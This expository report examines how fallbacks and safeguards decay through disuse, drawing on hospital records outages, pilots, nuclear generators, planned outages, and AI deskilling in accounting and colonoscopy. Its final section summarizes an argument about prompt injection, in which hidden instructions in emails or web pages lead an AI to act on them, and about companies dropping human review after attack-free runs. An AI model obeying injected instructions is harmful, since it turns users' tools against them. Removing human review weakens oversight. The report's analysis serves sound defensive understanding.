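chance of error = γ × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−p(K − χ))))

The constants γ and p set how high the chance can go and how steeply it falls as knowledge grows. The safety threshold, χ, is the amount of knowledge the organization needs before the chance becomes low.

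These equations describe a loop in which an error raises attention, people learn, and errors become rarer. Attention then fades, knowledge fades after it, and errors become more common again. When Liu and Triantis gave the model a single error at month 20 and none afterwards, attention rose sharply and then faded, knowledge rose and fell more slowly, and both ended at zero. When they let attention depend on the current chance of an error, the simulated organization swung between learning and forgetting in smaller and smaller cycles until it settled. They expect real organizations to keep swinging because new disturbances keep arriving.

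The simulation assumes that attention fades, so it cannot be evidence that organizations forget. If Te is 12 months, attention falls to 37 percent of its peak after a year without errors and to 5 percent after three years, regardless of what anyone does. Liu and Triantis say that the model introduces no new data and that nobody has yet validated it against real organizations. The model does show that a cycle can arise without anyone being reckless if attention fades and knowledge lags behind it.

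Liu and Triantis also compared a firm focused on safety, with χ at 0.2, and one focused on profit, with χ at 0.8. The profit-focused firm made more errors and so ended up with more safety knowledge. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the modelers built the difference into their equation, which gives the safety-focused firm a lower chance of error for the same knowledge. If both firms have K at 0.5 and p is 10, for example, the profit-focused firm is about 20 times as likely to make an error.

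The model also leaves out every way of learning that doesn't begin with an error, such as drills, inspections and news of accidents elsewhere. If regular drills added a fixed amount of attention, b, every month, attention in a quiet period would settle at b × Te, where the monthly gain equals the loss, instead of falling to zero. With b at 0.05 and Te at 12 months, that level is 0.6. Field studies would be needed to test whether real drills sustain attention in this way.

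### How chance can look like learning

Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder argue in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) that commonly used statistical methods can make random data look like evidence of learning from failure. Researchers typically test whether an organization becomes less likely to fail as its count of past failures rises, but this can seem to happen even if nobody learns anything.

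An example simpler than the methods in published studies shows one way it can arise. Many organizations each launch three rockets, and every launch has a 50 percent chance of failing, whatever happened before. For each organization, a researcher calculates how often a launch failed when the previous one had failed. Six of the eight equally likely records include a launch that came straight after a failure.

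| Record | Launches straight after a failure | Share of those that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail, fail | 2 | 100% |
| Fail, fail, succeed | 2 | 50% |
| Fail, succeed, fail | 1 | 0% |
| Fail, succeed, succeed | 1 | 0% |
| Succeed, fail, fail | 1 | 100% |
| Succeed, fail, succeed | 1 | 0% |

The last column averages 42 percent, although the true chance of failure is 50 percent. The same calculation for launches straight after a success gives an average failure rate of 58 percent. The researcher would wrongly conclude that these organizations learn from failure and grow careless after success, although a coin toss decides the outcome of each launch.

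The error comes from giving each organization equal weight. The two records that begin with two failures supply half of the launches in the table but make up only a third of the average. Pooling all eight launches gives the correct failure rate of four in eight.

Pooling data across organizations also causes a problem, because their failure rates differ. Suppose half of them fail on 10 percent of launches, half fail on 50 percent, and none of them learn. In the pooled data, 43 percent of launches after a failure would fail, compared with 24 percent after a success, because most failures belong to the worse organizations. One failure would seem to make another more likely. To avoid this error, a researcher has to compare each organization with itself, then correct for the bias this comparison introduces.

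The distortion is smaller in longer records. If organizations each made 50 launches, with a constant chance of failure equal to the overall rate in Madsen and Desai's data, the simple average would show failures on 7.5 percent of launches right after a failure and 9.4 percent of launches right after a success. With 500 launches each, the figures would be 9.1 and 9.3 percent. Whether this kind of bias matters for the launch study depends on its exact model and on how much of the data came from organizations with short records.

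General progress can also mislead researchers. Rockets improved between 1957 and 2004 partly because materials and electronics did. An organization's total of past failures can only grow over time, so an analysis that doesn't fully adjust for general progress will attribute some of it to those failures. Desai and Madsen (2022) themselves note in *Take Your Time?* that accumulating experience is inherently tied to the timing of an organization's activities.

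Bennett and Snyder found no direct evidence of learning in liver transplants, but their result concerns one field, and failing to find an effect is weaker than showing that there is none. Transplant teams may already investigate every death, or may have had less left to learn than rocket builders did in 1957. Still, the result makes the agreement among existing studies less impressive than their number suggests, because studies that share a method can share its bias.

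### Surgeons who learned from success

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, found almost the reverse of the launch result. They followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations over ten years as the surgeons adopted a new technique. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes.

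The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to blame their own failures on bad luck or circumstances, and other people's failures on something those people did. A surgeon who blames a death on how sick the patient was has no reason to change anything. A launch failure is harder to explain away, because outsiders investigate it and publish their findings. Both studies could therefore be right, one about individuals judging themselves and the other about organizations under outside scrutiny. If so, a hospital should not let the people who ran a failed drill decide on their own why it failed.

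The bias in the three-rocket example makes a person's own failures look more useful than they are, so it cannot easily explain why KC and colleagues found that surgeons' own failures were not very useful. But if their analysis did not fully adjust for differences in skill, it could have made those failures look less useful than they were, because weaker surgeons would have had more failures in the past and would go on to have more.

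The study gives no reason to trust a record without failures, because each success was an operation in which a surgeon used the technique and could see what worked. The surgeons' experience does support practicing with the fallback, including sessions that go well for staff as well as ones designed to expose faults.

### What the researchers counted

None of these studies directly measured the condition of a backup. They measured outcomes that a neglected backup might affect, but so could many other factors.

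| Study | What the researchers tracked | What could change it while every fallback stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Desai | Failed and successful launches | A more reliable main engine |
| Haunschild and colleagues | Drug firms' errors and their mix of safe and innovative work | A promising new field of research |
| Gallagher | Flood insurance policies | The price of insurance |
| KC and colleagues | Results of heart operations | Sicker patients |
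| Bennett and Snyder | Results of liver transplants | Better drugs against rejection |

Accident counts are a particularly crude measure because they don't show whether a fallback fails more often or people need it more often. If the yearly risk of losing both a main system and its fallback rises from 0.0025 to 0.01 over ten quiet years, a fourfold increase in either could explain the change.

To find out whether backups fail more often after long disuse, researchers would have to record the outcome of every demand on a backup, along with the dates of the last demand and the last test. Suppose a paper fallback fails in 10 percent of outages at hospitals that have used it recently and in 20 percent at hospitals that have not. Researchers would need about 200 outages in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. If each hospital has one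 long outage a decade, they would have to follow 400 hospitals for ten years. One surprise drill at each of those hospitals could provide 400 trials in a single year.

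## Fallbacks in daily service: field studies, tests and planned outages

In 2015, inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked 400 hospitals how they prepared for losing their electronic records. *Hospitals Largely Reported Addressing Requirements for EHR Contingency Plans* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2016) summarizes the answers, which are evidence about the state of a fallback that doesn't come from an accident investigation. The answers are self-reported, and nobody has run surprise drills at that many hospitals. Similar field evidence exists for airline pilots' manual skills and for standby generators at nuclear plants. Plants test these generators much more often than most hospitals test their paper charts.

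### Plans, forms and exercises

The inspectors chose the 400 hospitals at random from 3,949 that had received federal payments for using electronic records, and about 86 percent replied. The alternate site in the table is a second set of computers that can take over the records.

| Preparation | Hospitals reporting it |
|---|---|
| Supply paper forms | 100% |
| Maintain a generator | 98% |
| Have a written plan for an outage | 95% |
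| Test the generator at least monthly | 89% |
| Train and test staff on the plan | 81% |
| Keep enough forms for eight hours | 77% |
| Try out the plan with tests and exercises | 45% |
| Test the alternate site at least quarterly | 25% |

More than twice as many hospitals had a written plan as had tested one. This is partly because federal security rules require a plan but give hospitals some discretion over testing it. Large hospitals were more likely than small ones to train staff and keep the plan up to date, but the share that ran exercises did not differ significantly. The inspectors did not check the answers, and hospitals that were breaking the rules may have been less likely to reply, so preparedness could be worse than reported.

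The inspectors also visited six hospitals. Staff at one said they avoided drills because shutting down the records system unnecessarily would put patients at risk. Managers at another found the cost of duplicate hardware and software hard to support, particularly because the hospital had never had a disruption that called for them. This was only one hospital, and its managers may have been right to doubt that the backup was worth the cost.

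In the year before the survey, 59 percent of hospitals had at least one unplanned outage, and about a quarter of those hospitals reported delays in patient care. One-fifth of the hospitals with outages, or about 12 percent of all hospitals, had one that lasted more than eight hours. At that rate, a hospital has a long outage about once every eight years, which is close to the rate assumed earlier for the two hypothetical hospitals. A nurse who stays three years has about a 31 percent chance of being on the staff during a long outage, and she may be off duty when it happens.

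Better computers can make this practice even rarer. Three of the six hospitals said their technical backups had helped keep the records running, and when such backups work, clinical staff may not notice a disruption. That is good for patients, but nurses then get fewer chances to chart on paper before an outage that the backup computers cannot cover. Only 1 percent of the hospitals with outages blamed hackers in 2015. In January 2016, however, a hospital in California reported that ransomware, malicious software that locks a system until the owner pays, had disabled its records for about a week, while an eight-hour supply of paper forms would have run out on the first day.

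### When staff have to use paper

Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described a safety problem during an outage. In 46 percent of these, downtime procedures were missing or staff had not followed them. According to Davis, in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, the reports came from three years at a large health system in the Mid-Atlantic and included scheduled outages. About half involved laboratory work, and identifying patients was the biggest difficulty.

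Safety reports, like accident reports, leave out the outages that staff handled well, so the 46 percent does not measure the chance that a ward's procedures will fail. The figure also combines two faults with different remedies. A missing procedure is a fallback that never worked, but staff may ignore an existing procedure because they have lost the skill to follow it, because practice has drifted or because the instructions are useless.

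The two sources are consistent. Nearly every hospital can have a plan while many outage incidents involve a missing or unused procedure, because a hospital's plan may not cover every department and the people on duty may not know it. In *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write that most hospitals are not adequately prepared, but they state this as background to their study rather than as a counted result.

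A London hospital compared its paper charts with the electronic ones after an unplanned outage in critical care. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, reported 26 medication errors and one missing allergy among 47 patients. Pharmacists had double-checked charts during the outage, but not consistently, because of its timing. Staff also make medication errors on ordinary days, so without a count from an ordinary day, nobody can tell how many of the 26 the outage caused.

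*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* reports that workload rose substantially, but the effects on patients' length of stay and on crowding varied. During the breakdown, two sites kept administrative data on paper and a third used spreadsheets. The researchers think preparation was probably important, but they could only observe the breakdown, and they note that deliberately causing one on that scale would be neither practical nor ethical.

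*Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of expert opinion in western Austria, points out that an outage of electronic records partly or fully disables automatic checks, such as verification of a patient's identity. It also treats the return to normal as a hazard, because staff have to copy the paper results back into the computer and match them to the right patients. An exercise that ends as soon as the system is restored leaves out this step.

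### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are the fallback when cockpit automation fails, and researchers can test them in a simulator without waiting for a failure. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots fly with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

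The researchers first tested how well pilots flew by hand. In the easiest condition, the autopilot flew the plane. In a harder one, the pilot moved the controls but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and an automatic throttle set the engine power. In the hardest, pilots had only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced this way, yet most did it fairly well. As they descended towards the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

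When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they held their assigned speed better with less automation. They missed it 38 percent of the time with the flight director and automatic throttle, but 6 percent of the time with neither. Casner and colleagues suspect from other results that pilots may not fully understand the automatic throttle when they use it without the autopilot.

The pilots did much worse at tasks that depend on thinking. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and shows the plane's position on a map, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned this in training, but none had practiced it recently.

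| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading away from the airport | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. The pilots still knew how to operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

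Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. In the hardest case, every airspeed reading was wrong. All 16 pilots said there was a problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. After the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power. Pilots who said they practiced handling confusing instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

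These results don't directly measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody tested the same pilots before they began using automation or compared them with pilots who had never used it. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did test the same pilots twice. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. American rules allow for this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but may not fly by instruments after more than six months away.

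Airline pilots could keep their navigation skills fresh by following what the computer does, but a simulator study found some evidence that not all of them do. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots to classify what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had wandered from the flight 20 percent of the time when the navigation computer was running and 5 percent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. Weaker pilots may also be more easily distracted for some other reason.

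If an airline checked its pilots by having them steer by hand along a route set by the computer, it would mostly be testing the kind of skill that lasts. Like HSE's partial valve test, this check would miss the same faults every time.

### A benchmark from nuclear plants

Emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants must be ready to start immediately, even if a plant goes many decades without using them in an emergency (Nuclear Engineering International). In *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, Ma (2023) analyzed the records of 242 of these generators for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Plants start each generator roughly 20 times a year, and the main group failed to start about 2.2 times in every 1,000 attempts.

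More than 95 percent of those starts are tests, which might make the generators look more reliable than they would be in an emergency. Ma checked this against 597 occasions between 2003 and 2022 when the plant's emergency circuits lost voltage. At the usual rate, about 1.3 failures to start would be expected, and there were none. The tests therefore seem to be a fair guide to real demands, at least for starting, although 597 successes rule out only failure rates above 0.5 percent, which is more than twice the usual rate.

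A generator must also keep running after it starts. On industry averages, it has a 0.3 percent chance of failing during its first hour of running and about a 0.1 percent chance in each later hour. Over an eight-hour emergency, the total chance of failure is about 1.4 percent. The chance that the generator is already out of service for testing or maintenance is slightly higher, at 1.5 percent. Counting only failed starts would put its unavailability at 0.2 percent, but the chance that it does not supply power throughout the emergency is nearer 3 percent.

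The figures can also be used to estimate roughly what testing achieves. If every failed start comes from a fault that arose since the previous start, then with 20 starts a year, new faults appear at about 0.044 a year. A generator that nobody had started for ten years would then have a 36 percent chance of not starting. The strain of starting causes some failures, which biases this estimate upward, but aging fuel and batteries could bias it downward. No plant leaves its generators alone for ten years, so the estimate can't be checked against untested generators. The low failure rate also reflects maintenance, inspections and strict rules.

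An average can also hide poor equipment. Seven generators from two manufacturers had a total of 63 failures, about three times as many as expected from the industry average. Frequent tests also don't guarantee that anyone will act on a fault. In January 2025 the NRC cited the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania for not promptly identifying and correcting a problem that left one of its generators inoperable.

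Plants can tolerate imperfect generators because they have several. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, modeled the complete emergency power systems of 93 reactors with industry-wide failure data. A system that needs at least one of its two generators to work has, on average, about a 0.3 percent chance of failing at some point in 24 hours. The chance is about 0.04 percent for systems that need one of four or more. If two generators failed independently at the average rates, both would be lost about 0.2 percent of the time. The model's figure for two generators is higher partly because it includes shared equipment, such as cooling, and causes that can disable several generators together.

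### Outages on purpose

A fallback can also go untested because the main system is too reliable, and engineers at Google dealt with this by making the main system fail. Chubby is an internal service that lets programs on many machines coordinate, for example by agreeing which one is in charge. In Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Marc Alvidrez explains that the worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that teams began to build services on it as if it would never fail. When it did, those services failed too, often in ways that users could see.

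The engineers had set an availability target for Chubby and decided that it should meet the target without greatly exceeding it. If no real failure has brought availability down to the target in a given quarter, they take Chubby down themselves. A hypothetical target of 99.99 percent would allow about 13 minutes of downtime in a quarter. If a quarter has already had a long real outage, they don't need to plan one, because the other teams have had their test.

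Planned outages limit how long Chubby can run without failure. If a team builds a service that cannot cope without Chubby, an outage soon exposes the problem, while the people responsible probably still remember how the service works. Outages also reach services that Chubby's own engineers may not know about, which a checklist would miss. Some users may notice the outage, so the method suits systems whose users can tolerate a brief failure.

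Hospitals also plan outages, usually to upgrade or maintain their systems, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the hospitals its inspectors visited relied on these outages to train staff too. But hospitals have good reason to schedule them for the quietest possible time. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes an outage at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that lasted from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning. The staff knew about it in advance and had an emergency ordering system. Doctors placed 22 orders during the outage, and these took an average of about 19 minutes to complete. Even if all 22 had gone perfectly, that would rule out only failure rates above 13 percent per order, and it would be weak evidence of how the system would perform on a busy afternoon with no warning.

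No published comparison seems to show that planned outages reduce later harm. Alvidrez's account explains the reasoning behind Google's practice but gives no figures for user-visible failures with and without it. A benefit is plausible, because a team whose service crashes during a planned outage will probably repair it, but Google's services changed in many other ways at the same time. A stronger test would apply planned outages to a random half of the services and compare how the two halves fared in the next real outage.

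Hospital surveys could provide a weaker comparison. About 200 of the hospitals that answered the inspectors' questionnaire had an unplanned outage, and the questionnaire covered both exercises and delays in care. That sample would be just about large enough to detect a halving of delays at hospitals that ran exercises compared with those that did not. But hospitals that run exercises may differ in other ways, and they may be better at noticing delays and more willing to report them.

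### The case against testing

Testing takes a fallback out of service, at least briefly. According to the NRC, a diesel generator and a backup water pump failed at the South Texas nuclear plant in 1993 while another generator was out for maintenance. Testing too often can therefore make a fallback less available. If latent faults appear at a rate of 0.05 a year and each test makes the fallback unavailable for two hours, unavailability is lowest with a test about every five weeks. Testing more often than that adds more downtime than it saves by finding faults earlier.

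Tests can also wear equipment out. Nuclear plants used to test their diesel generators with frequent fast starts from cold. In 1984 the NRC encouraged them, in Generic Letter 84-15, to do fewer of these starts because they were damaging the engines. Plants could still test the generators but warm the engines first or load them more gradually. But a gentler test is less like an emergency, when the generator has to start at once.

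The hospital that avoided drills for fear of harming patients had a reasonable worry, but it would probably face an outage anyway. In a drill, managers can choose the time, bring in extra staff and turn the screens back on if a patient is in danger. They can also have nurses chart on paper while the computers stay on. This would reveal a form with no space for the new pumps' settings, but not how the ward copes when nobody can look up an allergy. Pilots have a better option because they can practice in a simulator, where those in the 747 experiment came close to stalling dozens of times between them without putting anyone in danger.

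An easy test can leave people too confident. Suppose a ward's staff think their paper fallback has an 80 percent chance of working in a long daytime outage. They try it for an hour at night, a test that a sound fallback would pass 99 percent of the time and an unsound one 90 percent. A pass should raise their confidence only to about 81 percent. If they take it as proof and cancel the daytime drill, the test has probably left the ward less prepared than before.

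Chernobyl is the most serious objection, because the reactor there exploded during a test of an emergency power arrangement. If the plant lost outside electricity, its standby diesels would need about a minute to start powering the reactor's cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam had been cut off could power the pumps in the meantime. A test the year before had failed because the power ran down too quickly. On April 25, 1986, they prepared to try again on Unit 4 during a planned shutdown.

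The electricity grid's controller then asked the plant to keep supplying power, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to the night shift. As the operators reduced power, it fell almost to zero. To raise it again, they withdrew most of the control rods, which slow the reaction, and the reactor became unstable. After starting the test, they pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods went back in, but because of their design they briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. Specialists had observed this effect at a similar plant in Lithuania in 1983. *INSAG-7* (1992), the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's revised account, puts much more of the blame on the reactor's design than the group's first report did.

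The emergency shutdown was thus a fallback with a dangerous fault, and the test helped create the conditions in which that fault mattered. The episode supports deciding in advance when to call off a test, since the plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat from the reactor and the operators went ahead at about 200. It is a poor argument against routine proof tests, such as starting a diesel every few weeks, because the engineers were using a live reactor to try out an arrangement that had not yet worked.

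## Automated and AI-assisted work

When software takes over a task that people used to do by hand, their ability to do it becomes the backup. Discussions of automation and AI often mix the claim that users lose the skill they would need if the software stopped with the claim that companies building AI relax their own safeguards because nothing terrible has happened yet. These claims concern different people and need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

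### An accounting firm drops its software

The closest case study of users losing a skill comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, call it AccComp to protect its identity. One of its units keeps the books for other companies, including records of fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. Accountants record these assets' loss of value over time as depreciation. In AccComp's home country, the accounts and the tax return often need different depreciation figures. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and deducts €10,000 a year in its accounts but €25,000 a year for tax. After three years the two records differ by €45,000. If nobody tracks the difference, the books stop matching, and the cause may be years old.

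In 2008 AccComp bought a program for fixed-asset accounting. It calculated depreciation, received updates when the law changed, produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form, and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. It worked correctly for about seven years. In 2015 managers replaced it and the firm's main accounting system with a single new system, to make the firm's software more uniform. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to doing much of the work in Excel.

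Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants didn't know the old program had been doing it. AccComp had to call in consultants from the program's maker to trace and correct the errors.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants came to rely more on the program because it saved time and its reports gave them no reason to doubt it. They stopped following how it reached its figures, although it had a function that explained them, and stopped keeping up with the rules. One accountant recalled tuning out during training because the software already had the rules built in. Another copied the program's suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office. With less practice and less attention, they forgot how to do the task or never learned it properly.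 That made the manual work harder and the program more attractive, so they relied on it even more.

A second vicious circle involved the managers. Because the unit was performing well, they saw no need to enforce training. They made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others, but only encouraged the rest to attend, and nobody assessed what they knew. That accountant was unhappy about the change of system and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining knowledge of how to do the job by hand.

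This case is better evidence about periods without failure than the inquiries into the Fukushima condenser or the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, because the staff themselves linked their inattention to the program's good record. One said there had been "no danger, because [FAMSyst] worked" (FAMSyst is the researchers' name for the program). The case also shows that an organization can need its fallback even if the main system never fails, since here a decision by managers created the need.

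The evidence still has serious limits. It comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, not all of whom had worked with the program. The interviews began in late 2016, after the errors had come to light, so people were explaining a failure they already knew about. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before, during or after the seven years. Two of them had joined about the time the program arrived and had never mastered the harder cases, so they had less skill to lose.

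The researchers also fitted their account to a template from management theory, in which a quick fix gradually weakens a more lasting solution. The circles they describe therefore come partly from the template. Professional accountants who reviewed the model found it understandable and relevant to their work, which makes it plausible but does not test it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) also describes a firm that dropped its fixed-asset software, but this appears to be the same case, so it adds no independent support.

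The firm recovered. Accountants studied old client records, worked backwards from the program's spreadsheets and attended newly compulsory training, and by the middle of 2017 their skills were clearly improving. Seven years of saved time may have been worth two difficult years, but the managers hadn't knowingly made that trade, because they didn't realize how much their staff depended on the program. They could have found out with a small proof test, in which an accountant prepared one client's report by hand each year and compared it with the program's version. The first test would probably have revealed the missing depreciation differences.

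### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the tool arrived, while doctors got used to it.

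The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done with the tool off. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

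Unlike the accounting study, this one measured performance on real work. But every center adopted AI, so there was no comparison group of doctors working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists general trends, a different mix of patients and the time of year as other possible explanations.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the study. The centers used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

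The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the two centers that had started with the highest detection rates. This could partly be regression to the mean, since unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Five of the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections but only about a quarter of the later examinations. The other 14 doctors' detection rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, about as often as before, but these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

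Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue that their results are unlikely to reflect ordinary changes over time, because the skills of such experienced doctors would probably not change much in three months. That reasoning also counts against lost skill as the explanation. The doctors were also still doing nearly half their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice.

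Reduced attention fits better. A doctor who is used to having growths pointed out may search less actively even when the tool is off, much as people in the monitoring experiments missed failures they were capable of noticing. Such a doctor may need only a reminder, whereas one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

Another suggestion is that the doctors shifted their effort elsewhere. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. That could improve examinations with AI, but it would not help a patient whose doctor has to work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without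 AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it off. Replying to this and other letters, members of the Polish team said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

### What the follow-up studies found

Norwegian researchers later tested whether any loss persists once doctors stop using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimeters or larger. Polyps include adenomas and other growths, so the resulting rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

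| Doctors | Detection before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors, Budzyń and colleagues | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| 6 experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after giving up AI |
| 7 less experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after giving up AI |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may last only as long as doctors regularly work with AI. If so, reduced attention would also explain the effect better than lost skill would.

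Their study doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a rise of about 2 percentage points to a fall of about 5, nearly as large as the Polish fall. AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

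Other studies are more reassuring but also have weaknesses. An editorial from October 2025, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study used a single center, some of its researchers had helped develop the AI system, and doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. The editorial also wrongly states that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced.

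Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees taught with AI later did better in their own colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak, though it is somewhat stronger for a temporary drop in performance.

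### When an AI service goes down

In the accounting study, AccComp's managers planned the loss of the software, and in the colonoscopy study, the endoscopy centers switched their tools on and off by date, so nobody in either study lost software without warning. An unexpected outage of an AI service that people use to write, program or analyze data would be harder to cope with. It could interrupt a task halfway through, and it might affect a whole office at once, so that no one could ask a colleague with a working tool for help. A second AI service might help, unless too many other people switch to it at the same time and overload it.

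Slower work during an AI outage does not by itself show that people have lost skill. Suppose a programmer completed ten tasks a week before using an AI assistant, completes 15 with it, and works at a rate of nine a week when it is down. Of the six-task drop, five tasks reflect the loss of a useful tool, and at most one could reflect lost skill. Her company could not separate the two without a record of her output before she had the assistant.

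The length of an outage also matters. During a forty-minute outage, people can answer email or take an early lunch and leave the hard tasks until the service returns, so the outage tests their fallback no more than a quiet night tested the paper charts. An outage of several days would force them to do the hard tasks themselves.

Outages could still make good natural experiments, because their timing doesn't depend on any one user's skill. Researchers could compare each person's work during a long outage with their work before they adopted AI, and check whether the gap is wider for those who have used it longest. They would need to measure mistakes as well as speed, since AccComp's accountants kept producing reports and their errors went unnoticed for months.

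### Taking an absence of attacks for security

The claim about AI developers concerns safeguards rather than skills. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were normalizing deviance (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). Rehberger is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI system reads, and the system follows them.

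Rehberger argues that AI models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies increasingly let their output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies then relax their guard or stop having a person check the output because "it worked last time". He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

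The logic is sound. If an AI assistant has processed 10,000 emails without trouble but none contained an attack, its defenses are untested, like the paper charts a ward hasn't used during its good years. Attackers can also keep trying, and may wait until a system is worth attacking. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, a defense that stops 99 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of letting at least one through.

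The person who approves the system's actions is a backup for those defenses. If that person has never refused anything, the system may be safe, nobody may have attacked it, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. A company that removes the reviewer because of this record cannot know which explanation is true.

It is harder to show that companies are behaving this way, and that "deviance" is the right name for it. NASA had a written standard that hot gas should never reach the O-rings, and investigators could document each departure from it. Many AI products never had an equivalent rule. A company that has always let its assistant send emails without approval has not drifted from a better standard, though the one it set may be poor. Rehberger's description fits a company that used to require approval and stopped after a run of good results. In the passages Willison quotes, Rehberger says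 this is happening but does not name a company that has done it.

### Four mechanisms and three disasters

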